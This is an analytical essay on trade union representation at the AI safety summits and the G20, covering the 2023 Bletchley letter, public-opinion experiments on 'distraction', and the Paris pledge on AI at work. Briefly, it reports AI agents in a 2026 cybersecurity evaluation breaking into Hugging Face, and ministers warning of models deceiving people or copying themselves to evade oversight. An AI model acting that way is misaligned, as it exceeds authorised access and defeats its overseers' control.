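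The United Kingdom has confirmed that it will host the G20 in 2027 and was already discussing its plans with partners in early 2026 (Snower, *Towards Reconstitution of the G20*, 2026). The British government has shown some willingness to listen to outsiders. In May, the Treasury helped organise a meeting with non-government experts on development finance (DFI, *Meeting on Development Finance Issues for G20 Presidency*, 2026). In September, British officials joined think tanks and civil society groups at a workshop on the presidency (Ditchley Foundation, *From basics to breakthroughs*, 2026).

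British unions also have contacts to build on. A British minister, Alison McGovern, attended the Labour 20 summit in South Africa, according to the TUC. But in early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the UK would recognise Labour 20 or bring back the employment working group. The UK could recognise Labour 20 without bringing back the working group, especially since many G20 members want fewer groups. Unions would then have official status again, but labour officials would still not be drafting a text that unions could try to change.

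## The 2023 Bletchley letter and the dispute over speculative risk

Unions have a standing right to be heard at the OECD and a place at the G20 when the host is willing, but they had neither at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government chose the subject and drew up the guest list. Two days before the summit opened, unions and campaign groups published an open letter objecting to both. Their objection to the guest list remains strong, but their objection to the subject was always more doubtful, and later events have weakened it.

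### How the UK planned the summit

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the agenda to two kinds of risk, mainly from frontier AI: misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack, and loss of control. It defined AI safety far more broadly, as preventing many types of harm, including economic harm to individuals. But it left bias, misinformation and "the potential for mass automation" to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, so that the summit would not duplicate their work.

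The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted governments to agree on the first international statement about these risks. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI…* that he was pressing them to warn of "catastrophic harm". But publicly he was calmer. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said in a speech on 26 October that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised.

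The UK government planned for around 100 participants who had "already done thinking in this area". About 150 came, according to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, 27 foreign governments and seven international organisations. No trade union is on the list, and neither is the ILO, although the United Nations is.

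Ministers and officials also consulted people who would not attend the summit. A summary of this work, also published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 24 events and six partner organisations, none of them a union. The government did hear from some participants who worried that even safely deployed AI could cost people their jobs, particularly in the creative industries. But one of the partners was techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, which also got a place at the summit, while no workers' organisation had a comparable role.

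### The letter and its signatories

The TUC wrote to Sunak together with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. They gathered more than 100 signatories and released the letter on 30 October.

Several of the largest union bodies signed the letter, including the ITUC, the ETUC, the AFL-CIO, UNI Global Union, UNI's European branch and IndustriALL, according to UNI Europa's *UNI joins call to include workers’ voices at AI Safety Summit*. Computer Weekly named the British unions Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Education Union, the National Union of Journalists, the transport union TSSA and United Tech and Allied Workers as signatories. The shopworkers' union Usdaw announced that it had signed in *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023).

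The memberships of these bodies overlap, so the other signatories are better evidence of wide support. They included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies.

The phrase "speculative risks" comes from the press release, not the letter. In the release, the organisers contrasted such risks with threats "in the here and now". Connected by Data published its version as *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), and the other two organisers published almost the same text. In the letter, which the TUC reproduced in full, the signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. They added that the companies building these systems were now trying to shape the rules.

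The letter's wording is milder than the press release's. The signatories considered existential risks remote and thought the government focused on them too much, but they did not deny that such risks exist. They argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Abby Burke of Open Rights Group used the harshest phrase, "future, apocalyptic risks", in a comment for the press release, but Computer Weekly attributed it to the letter, and so to every union that had signed. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, discussed only representation and "immediate threats" in her comment.

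### The argument in four premises

The letter is short and leaves part of its reasoning unstated. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI already harms workers and other people.
2. Catastrophic risks from frontier AI are speculative.
3. Attention to these risks crowds out attention to present harms.
4. People whom AI affects should have a say in how governments deal with it.

The signatories could conclude from the first three premises that the summit had the wrong priorities. They never stated the third outright, but without it, it is hard to see what harm an excessive focus on frontier AI would do. They needed only the first and last premises to conclude that workers deserved a seat.

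There is good evidence that AI was already harming people. The signatories mentioned dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. At the AI and Society Forum in London the day before the summit, TUC policy officer Mary Towers said employers were using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. She said this could make the pace of work unsustainable and leave people struggling to challenge decisions. The OECD's surveys supported her claim about the pace of work. The government disputed none of this and argued only that other forums should deal with it.

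However, some of the unions' own concerns were forecasts. Usdaw cited an estimate that nine in ten British employees would need to retrain by 2030, and mass job loss from AI was also only a prediction in 2023. A summit that refused to discuss anything speculative would have had to leave out retraining and job loss too.

### What "speculative" could mean

A risk can be called speculative because the harm has not happened yet, or because there is no good reason to expect it. People at the summit accepted that no AI system had caused a catastrophe by October 2023. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's chairs' notes, summarises a roundtable on loss of control. Participants concluded that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they thought there was too little evidence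 to rule out such a threat from future models. They suggested that this might justify tighter restrictions on frontier AI, or even a pause in some parts of its development.

The signatories' description also applied to only half the agenda. Participants in the roundtable on misuse judged that GPT-4 and similar models, which anyone could use at the time, already made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons.

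Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk reply that a danger can deserve attention before anyone can prove it. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI "doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The title of a scholarly reply, *Big bang, low bar*, sums up the opposing principle that the worse the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill ten million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Unions apply a similar principle to workplace safety when they expect an employer to repair a cracked boiler before it explodes.

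Nobody knows how to measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, whereas an engineer can inspect a boiler. Anyone could make a remote danger look urgent by multiplying an invented probability by a large enough number of deaths. Surveys of experts help only a little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites one in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. This shows that the concern is not confined to a fringe or to company executives, but the survey only collects opinions. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

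By 2026 the word "speculative" was much harder to defend. Participants in the 2023 roundtable had said that AI systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed to plan over time and could do little in the real world. None of these reasons still holds for the leading AI agents, which can work for hours on their own. In July 2026 people lost control of AI systems, at least temporarily, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

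No such incident is known to have led to a catastrophe, so whether one could is still a matter of judgement. The signatories' view was reasonable in October 2023, when most of the evidence on loss of control was theoretical. But loss of control has now happened without causing mass death, so a union that repeated the press release today would have to explain which of the two it meant.

### Whether one worry crowds out the other

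Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, went further than the letter at the AI and Society Forum. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, she argued that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and was a smokescreen for companies that wanted to evade responsibility. The risk could still be real even if companies prefer a debate about future models to one about their current products, as they may well do. Some of the ideas discussed at Bletchley would also have been expensive for them, including a possible government requirement that developers prove a model safe before releasing it. In the end the companies agreed only to support independent testing of their next models, so a sceptic could reply that they had conceded little.

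Many people concerned about catastrophic risk deny that there is a trade-off. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concedes that one concern sometimes distracts from another, but treats this as the exception. Some measures, such as legal protection for whistleblowers, would address both concerns.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

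The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

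If existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, the group that read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between these groups. The researchers adjusted the p-values for the large number of hypotheses they tested, and values below 0.05 usually count as statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
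|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01), February | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37), May | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051), May | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall in rated impact in May supports the distraction argument, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. However, half of the May participants were British and all of the June ones were American, so the June result does not entirely settle the question for Britain.

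The existential headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants in the June study still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. Gilardi concluded that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich (2025).

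Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give another reason to doubt that extinction warnings draw attention away from other concerns. They argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about immediate harms such as job disruption. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in finding effective messages. If they are right, unions have little to lose from talk of extinction, and campaigners who want the public to care about AI safety would benefit from talking about jobs.

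### The summit agenda

The experiments cannot settle the complaint about Bletchley, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A participant can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but a two-day meeting has limited time, and discussing loss of control leaves less of it for dismissal by algorithm. In this limited sense the crowding out was real, and the government had planned it. Of the four roundtables on risk on the first day, three were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one was about harm to society.

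Whether workers lost anything from the summit's focus on frontier risk depends on what happened elsewhere. The government had named the OECD as one of the forums for other risks, and TUAC has a recognised role there. But the OECD could not offer unions a meeting with as many national leaders and heads of AI companies. At home, Sunak did not want to rush into regulating AI of any kind and declared a "presumption to encourage" innovation. This reluctance explains the lack of new employment law on AI better than his interest in frontier risk does, and a summit on algorithmic management under him might not have led to any more legislation.

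Governments were also slow to act on frontier AI, despite the attention it received. In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists warned that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

Governments gave some attention to present harms. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union noted that AI was already used in employment, housing, health and justice and posed significant risks there. They listed fairness, human oversight, bias and privacy among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

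In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments mostly welcomed work in other forums on the everyday harms of AI. But their own agenda for further cooperation covered only frontier AI, with shared research, safety testing and later summits. The declaration mentions civil society but not workers, unions or social dialogue.

The chair's summary, published the next day, went somewhat further. Participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, and many thought governments should do both at once. The letter may have encouraged participants to make this point, but Sunak had made a similar one in his speech four days before the letter came out. There is even less reason to credit the letter with the passages in the declaration, because governments agreed the text only two days after the letter's release.

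### The claim to a seat

Workers would have had a good claim to attend the summit even if the signatories were wrong about speculative risk and the government was right to spend both days on frontier AI. A pandemic caused by a misused model would reach nurses and bus drivers early, and a cyberattack on a power station would endanger its staff. Employees of AI companies, some of whom belong to unions, may be the first to notice that a model is unsafe. The more serious the frontier risks, the more these people have at stake. The signatories could have made this argument without dismissing anyone else's concern.

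The government could reply that everyone has a stake in avoiding a catastrophe, but not everyone can attend the summit. It wanted people who had already studied the subject, and unions had done little work on it. When the Royal Academy of Engineering asked Towers which measures would make frontier AI safer, she suggested employment law measures, including worker consultation and transparency. These are sensible rules for software that manages people, but they would not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

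This reply would be more convincing if the government had applied its test to everyone. The guest list included techUK, the software company Salesforce and the electronics and entertainment group Sony. The government also gave places to several groups known mainly for their work on existing harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League, AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation. AI Now and Mozilla backed the letter, so criticism of the summit's priorities did not disqualify anyone. The guest list also weakens the claim by the letter's organisers that large technology companies dominated the event, since academia and civil society made up the larger share of organisations. Unions had a stronger complaint, because the government had invited almost every kind of interested organisation except unions.

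Usdaw's general secretary, Paddy Lillis, had a simpler explanation, which was that Conservative prime ministers had refused to engage with unions for thirteen years. He contrasted this with the pandemic, when unions helped to design the furlough scheme, which paid people whose work had stopped. Usdaw also agreed safety measures with ministers and retailers so that shops could reopen. Lillis was a political opponent of the government, but his example shows unions contributing practical knowledge during an emergency that few of their members had the scientific training to assess.

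Some people outside the labour movement agreed that unions should take part. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, and Russ Shaw, who leads the industry network London Tech Advocates, told Computer Weekly that they wanted more union involvement in later summits.

### The Seoul summit

South Korea and the UK jointly held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), again includes no trade union, Korean or international. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list, which would have repeated the earlier omission. The number of academic and civil society organisations fell from 46 at Bletchley to nine, while 18 companies and related bodies took part. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* (2024), from IFOW, a British institute that studies work, also describes civil society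 as barely represented.

There is no sign of a union protest at the Seoul summit on the scale of the Bletchley letter, although a smaller statement could easily have gone unnoticed outside Korea. The known complaint came from six Korean civil society groups, none of them a union. They included digital rights campaigners, a lawyers' association and a coalition against the privatisation of healthcare. Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) objected that the government had not invited its critics and had disclosed too little about who would attend.

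The Korean groups welcomed international discussion of AI's dangers to both safety and human rights. They did not accuse the summit of focusing on the wrong risks or call anyone's fears speculative. They asked to take part and asked governments for binding rules. They also criticised their own government for warning about the misuse of AI while defending a bill that contained no penalties.

The UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists a ministerial discussion of AI's effects on the labour market, in a session that also covered energy and disinformation. In the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers supported retraining and the use of AI in industry to "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety", but did not mention job loss, surveillance or bargaining.

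The ministers recognised that a frontier AI model might pose severe risks if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which such risks become severe.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders made a broader promise to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions on governing AI. They named companies, academia and civil society as partners, but not unions. France's digital ambassador, Henri Verdier, gave unions more useful news when he announced that the next summit, in Paris, would have a separate track on the future of work, including social dialogue.

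## Unions at the Paris and New Delhi summits

No union was on the guest list for the first two AI summits. Labour leaders spoke at the third, in Paris in February 2025, where more than 70 employers also signed a pledge on AI at work. Unions had no visible part in the fourth, in New Delhi a year later. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes a series that set out to deal with safety and gradually lost that purpose. Unions therefore got their first proper hearing just as the hosts were giving less time to frontier risk, the subject that the Bletchley letter had criticised.

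### How work became a theme in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host. Nine months earlier in Seoul, a French diplomat had promised a separate track on the future of work. Unions had been asking for a place at the summits since the Bletchley letter. Their requests may have encouraged the French government to promise the track, but its reasons are unclear.

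The French Ministry of Labour ran an all-day conference on the first day of the Paris summit. Its programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), lists sessions on skills, working conditions and algorithmic management. Eric Manzi, deputy general secretary of the ITUC, sat on the afternoon's main panel with the French labour minister and the heads of the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers. In a later session, the ETUC's Isabelle Schömann and officials from five French union confederations were scheduled to debate employers' associations. Unions had no comparable role at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

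Manzi argued that AI would certainly change work but that the results were "not predetermined", according to an ITUC release published on Scoop as *AI Action Summit*. He wanted safeguards against workplace surveillance and unchecked algorithms in employment decisions, and stronger national and international regulation. The ITUC also demanded a binding ILO convention on platform work, and Labour 20 put that demand to the G20 later that year.

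Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, spoke on the summit's main stage with the head of the ILO and the chief executives of Airbus and the staffing company Adecco. She said that AI would probably displace "many millions" of workers within five years, even on modest projections, and that bargaining could make the change fair. UNI's *UNI GS to AI Action Summit* (2025) describes her as one of the few participants who spoke directly for workers. UNI also supported a presentation by Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator who represented data workers in Africa and elsewhere.

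French unions could also contribute to the Paris summit through the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly that includes both unions and employers. *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt général* (CESE, 2025) presents the council's opinion on AI as civil society's contribution to the summit. Members adopted the opinion in January by 99 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. CESE's EU counterpart, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), took part in a summit workshop with union leaders and chief executives.

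None of this gave unions a part in negotiating the governments' text. The CGT (2025), one of France's largest union confederations, acknowledged that it had been asked for a contribution, but strongly regretted that nobody had formally consulted it, the other French unions or their European and international organisations.

### What the employers promised

The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) commits companies to six objectives on social dialogue, skills, health and safety, discrimination, privacy, and fair treatment along the supply chain.

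The pledge goes further on collective bargaining than most government texts. Employers promise to promote social dialogue with worker representatives in decisions on the "adoption, deployment and assessment of AI systems", including through collective bargaining. Neither the OECD AI Principles nor the OECD's 2026 guidance for companies mentions bargaining over AI. However, an employer can promote bargaining without reaching an agreement or even recognising a union. A company with no union could set up a staff forum, discuss its new software there and claim to have kept the pledge.

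The promises on training are vaguer. Companies promise to "foster investments in human capital" and to support retraining together with unions and employers' organisations. The pledge also uses the OECD's phrase "fair transition". It sets no budget, number of workers to be trained or hours of training.

Under the most specific clause, on supply chains, signatories should require their AI suppliers to respect international standards for everyone who works on the data, including living wages, safe workplaces and basic labour rights. In 2024, G20 labour ministers had promised only to work towards protecting these workers.

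Suppose a French insurer that has signed the pledge buys a claims-handling system that data labellers in Nairobi helped to train. The insurer's union could ask when management first raised the purchase with staff, and whether the contract guarantees the labellers a living wage. Both questions have definite answers. The pledge wouldn't help the union judge whether the insurer had retrained enough claims handlers, because it doesn't define "enough". It also wouldn't stop the insurer from cutting their jobs.

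Unions may have influenced the pledge. Its preamble cites a joint statement by Labour 7 and its business counterpart on sharing productivity gains with workers. The commitment to living wages for data workers also fits UNI's campaign in Africa, and few employers would have volunteered such a costly promise. But the French labour ministry, which published the pledge and gave it a session at the conference, could have proposed the same clauses. No known account by a drafter shows whether unions influenced them.

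The signatories are also hard to identify. UNI's figure of more than 70 employers comes from a press release republished as ABWU's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025), which names none of them. The ministry's copy of the pledge has a placeholder where the signatories' logos should be. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announces that the firm joined 29 members of Impact AI, a French business network, in supporting the pledge. If UNI's total includes these companies, about two-fifths of the signatories came from one national network. Neither UNI nor KPMG names a frontier AI developer among the signatories.

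In the same release, Hoffman praised the first signatories but called the pledge "not a replacement for regulation". She wanted employers to turn it into action on bargaining and training.

### How the governments' statement compares

The governments set six priorities of their own, including AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". The table compares the pledge with the governments' statement, using the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

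| Subject | Employers' pledge | Governments' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | Promote it in decisions about AI, including through collective bargaining | Use AI to foster it; nothing on bargaining |
| Training | Invest in skills and support retraining with unions | Study AI's implications for training and use AI to develop skills |
| Data workers | Require suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages | Nothing |
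| Surveillance | Protect workers from the misuse of digital surveillance | Nothing |
| Follow-up | Companies assess themselves | A network of observatories studies AI and jobs |

The governments wrote that they wanted to use AI to encourage social dialogue, productivity and better working conditions, whereas unions want negotiation to decide how employers use AI. The governments may have drafted the sentence badly, but either way, a union could not cite it to argue that an employer should negotiate before installing a new system.

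The Canadian government lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, India and Brazil, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the UK found the statement unclear on global governance and weak on national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. Neither objection was about the wording on work, so we can infer little about the labour track from the refusals.

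### Whether anyone checked the pledge

Signatories of the pledge agreed to measure their own progress. An international working group was supposed to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies could then combine their first self-assessments and present the results at the G7 summit in France in 2026. The pledge encourages audits of AI's effects at work, but it does not assign unions or anyone else to audit the signatories.

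*Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, examined what such indicators might be. It found existing company-reporting measures that fit parts of the pledge, such as those on training, safety and social dialogue, but also critical gaps in how companies report the risks and opportunities of AI itself. It proposed a French-Canadian forum to develop voluntary indicators, which suggests that companies did not yet have an agreed set.

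The French government held a conference on 11 February 2026 to mark the summit's anniversary, which was the obvious occasion for a review. The programme, Ministères sociaux's *L’IA & le monde du travail* (2026), listed speakers including Evelyn Astor of the ITUC, Ben Richards of UNI and officials from the ETUC and the same five French confederations. Companies ranging from the electricity group EDF to a small biscuit maker were to describe their own experience with AI. No session title mentioned the pledge, and a few companies' accounts are not a check on what 70 companies have done.

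No agreed list of indicators, joint self-assessment or independent review was publicly known by early December 2026. Some employers may have kept their promises without reporting it, but the unions that welcomed the pledge have no public record they can use to challenge employers that broke theirs.

The governments did better on their much smaller promise, the network of observatories, which had its own session at the anniversary conference with officials from Germany, Italy, Brazil and the ILO. A British official was also on the programme, although the UK had not signed the statement. A related network of research labs, set up to study how people experience and negotiate AI in particular workplaces, published its first annual report, *AI@Work Labs* (2026), the day before the conference. Its findings could give unions useful evidence, but would not give them a right to be consulted.

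The union confederation Force Ouvrière reacted impatiently to the anniversary. In the subtitle of its *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, it asked whether there would finally be action. It wanted a French law and an EU directive on AI at work, and warned of a "wave of deregulation" in Europe. It also pointed to companies announcing job cuts while profits in the AI industry soared.

### The ETUC letter and the counter-summit

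On the day the Paris summit opened, the ETUC sent President Emmanuel Macron an open letter warning that efforts to make AI good for workers would fail if a few technology companies monopolised AI. According to Davies's *Major trade union group calls on Macron and AI Summit*, the ETUC asked governments to regulate AI at work, enforce competition law and break up the largest technology companies if necessary. It also asked for better union representation at future AI summits and other intergovernmental meetings on AI.

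Like the Bletchley letter, it came too late to have much effect on the governments' text. But this time the ETUC had some involvement, since Schömann had a speaking slot at the labour ministry's side conference the same day. The ETUC evidently did not consider that proper representation.

Less than a kilometre from the summit, critics held a "counter-summit" at the Théâtre de la Concorde. The philosopher Éric Sadin conceived it and a French journalists' union, the SNJ, helped organise it, according to the Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l’IA* (2025), a statement of support from artists' unions. In an article published by ZNetwork, Sadin called the journalists' backing "decisive". He wanted people from many professions to describe what AI was doing to their work.

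VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports several of these accounts. Sandrine Larizza, a CGT representative at France's public employment service, said managers were using AI to make staff work faster and cut their numbers, while jobseekers got worse answers. Marie Vairon of the postal union Sud PTT described around 40 AI projects being tested with postal workers. A scheduling tool had been in general use since 2023, but she considered its results inconclusive. At the postal bank, a chatbot was taking about 300,000 calls a month, and she feared that generative AI would next be used to coach the bank's advisers.

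These accounts come from union representatives and include no figures from the employers, so they cannot show how common such problems are. But they are much more concrete than anything in the governments' statement. The labour ministry's conference featured more research, including the OECD's survey of employers. The CGT took part in both events, which suggests it saw public criticism and official access as compatible.

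### What unions said about frontier safety in Paris

The Paris summit gave little attention to AI risk, which had dominated Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations used hotels around the city for presentations on security threats and company safety plans. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was given a back room. A speaker at the opening told delegates that existential risk was science fiction.

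In their statement, the governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but they did not mention loss of control or catastrophe. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott points out that they also did not mention the International AI Safety Report. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, as saying that the text "completely ignores" the consensus reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human AI.

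No union is known to have complained about this change. Manzi's and Hoffman's published remarks were entirely about work and inequality, and the reported demands in the ETUC letter concerned workplace rules, representation and market power. The CGT (2025) came closest to the subject of catastrophic harm in its contribution to the summit, which called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that humans must keep control. However, this demand concerns how armies use AI and would not cover a civilian model that evaded its developer's control.

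The Paris summit added a track on work, and workers gained a conference, a panel and a pledge. The summit is also a rough test of the claim behind the Bletchley press release, that attention to frontier risk comes at the expense of present harms. If that claim were right, present harms should have gained attention when frontier risk lost its place. Yet RUSI found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" as well. The big announcements were €109 billion of private investment in France and a €200 billion European fund, and investment seems to have taken up at least as much of the summit as labour did.

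### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, but the text of its declaration was ready before it began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a note to EU delegations dated 13 February, contains a complete version with only the number and names of the countries left blank. Union leaders who arrived for the opening therefore had little chance of changing the text.

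Work comes under the heading "Human Capital", in two sentences about skills. Governments call for better AI literacy, vocational training and training for public officials. They also "take note of" voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on developing an AI workforce, without endorsing either document or naming its authors.

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "worker", "job" or "employment", and it does not mention social dialogue, which the governments in Paris had included. It encourages people to learn about AI but makes no provision for those who lose their jobs and cannot retrain.

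The passage on safety is equally thin. Governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and agree that a better understanding of security would be useful, but do not mention loss of control. Frontier risk and labour rights therefore both received less attention in New Delhi than at the summits that had emphasised them, which is further evidence that less attention to one does not automatically mean more for the other.

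Many more governments supported this declaration than the Paris statement. By 26 February, 89 countries and the EU had endorsed it, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). They included every G7 member, even the United States and the UK, which had rejected the Paris statement. Governments probably found the declaration easier to sign because it required so little of them on labour and other issues.

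The sessions dealt with work in more depth than the declaration did. On the second day, speakers discussed data on AI and the labour market. NeGD's *Labour Market Resilience in Focus* (2026), from an Indian government agency, reports early signs that AI is putting pressure on younger workers' employment in exposed occupations. According to Udaya News (2026), speakers called for better measurement of how companies adopt AI and for investment in social protection as well as skills. One speaker, Ambassador Philip Thigo, argued in *AI Era Demands Skills & Social Protection for Job Market Resilience* (2026) that retraining alone would not be enough. TUAC would agree, but the declaration does not reflect this view.

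On the opening day, another panel discussed how AI could help India's 60 million jobseekers find work. Its members also suggested mandatory impact assessments, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Kicks Off* (2026). Separately, AI companies and other organisations voluntarily committed to producing evidence on how AI affects jobs and skills. Unions could use it in negotiations, though the companies would presumably decide what to release.

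The Institute for Human Rights and Business found in *India AI Summit* (2026) that job losses and conditions in data supply chains were marginal or absent in the more than 500 sessions. At least two sessions were about jobs, so "marginal" describes the coverage of job losses better than "absent". The institute also said discussion of retraining tended to focus on white-collar professions and neglect call-centre staff, transport workers and people in informal jobs.

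There is no known statement about the summit from the ITUC, UNI or an Indian union centre, and no known formal role for a union, though some unions may have attended or commented locally. TUAC issued a statement during the summit, but it was about the OECD's new guidance for companies, published the same week. In March, Indian affiliates of IndustriALL met in New Delhi and complained that workers were systematically excluded from decisions during rapid technological change, according to IndustriALL's *Indian unions unite around organizing and Just Transition* (2026). Their complaint was about industry in general and was not a response to the summit.

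When India held the G20 presidency in 2023, its government had to work with a Labour 20 group because the G20 had an established place for one, although the government insisted on choosing the group's chair. The AI summits have no such place for unions, so India could leave them out of the New Delhi summit without a dispute. France had included unions a year earlier, but this did not oblige the next host to do the same. India's ambassador to France helped to open the Paris anniversary conference five days before the New Delhi summit began, but the summit's declaration included none of the demands made by the conference's union speakers.

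### The Paris Call and the next summit

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a separate meeting on the safety of advanced AI. About 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, returned to the concerns of Bletchley. Governments and companies promised a common way of evaluating frontier models, including for misuse and loss of control, and a system for sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control.

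The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), contained six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK added. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

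Neither list includes a union. Three of the four civil society organisations work mainly on AI safety, and the fourth is a French foreign policy institute. The Canadian version remains open to new endorsements, so a union body could ask to endorse it, but the text is already finished.

The Paris Call's provisions for employees are about reporting danger, and the Call does not cover job loss, bargaining or algorithmic management. Developers recognise that their internal governance must include transparent reporting lines that protect their own researchers. Governments promise secure and confidential channels through which employees and other whistleblowers can report "systemic risks" without legal or professional retaliation. An engineer who discovered that a company had hidden a dangerous test result should be able to use such a channel, but a warehouse worker who reported that scheduling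 software was causing injuries probably could not, because the risk would be local.

Unions have useful experience here because they represent members whose employers punish them for reporting danger. They know how an employer can do this without openly dismissing someone, for example by withholding a promotion. The declaration gives unions no part in designing or running the channels and sets no date for opening them. There is no sign that a union proposed either provision. Researchers and AI company employees have an obvious interest in both.

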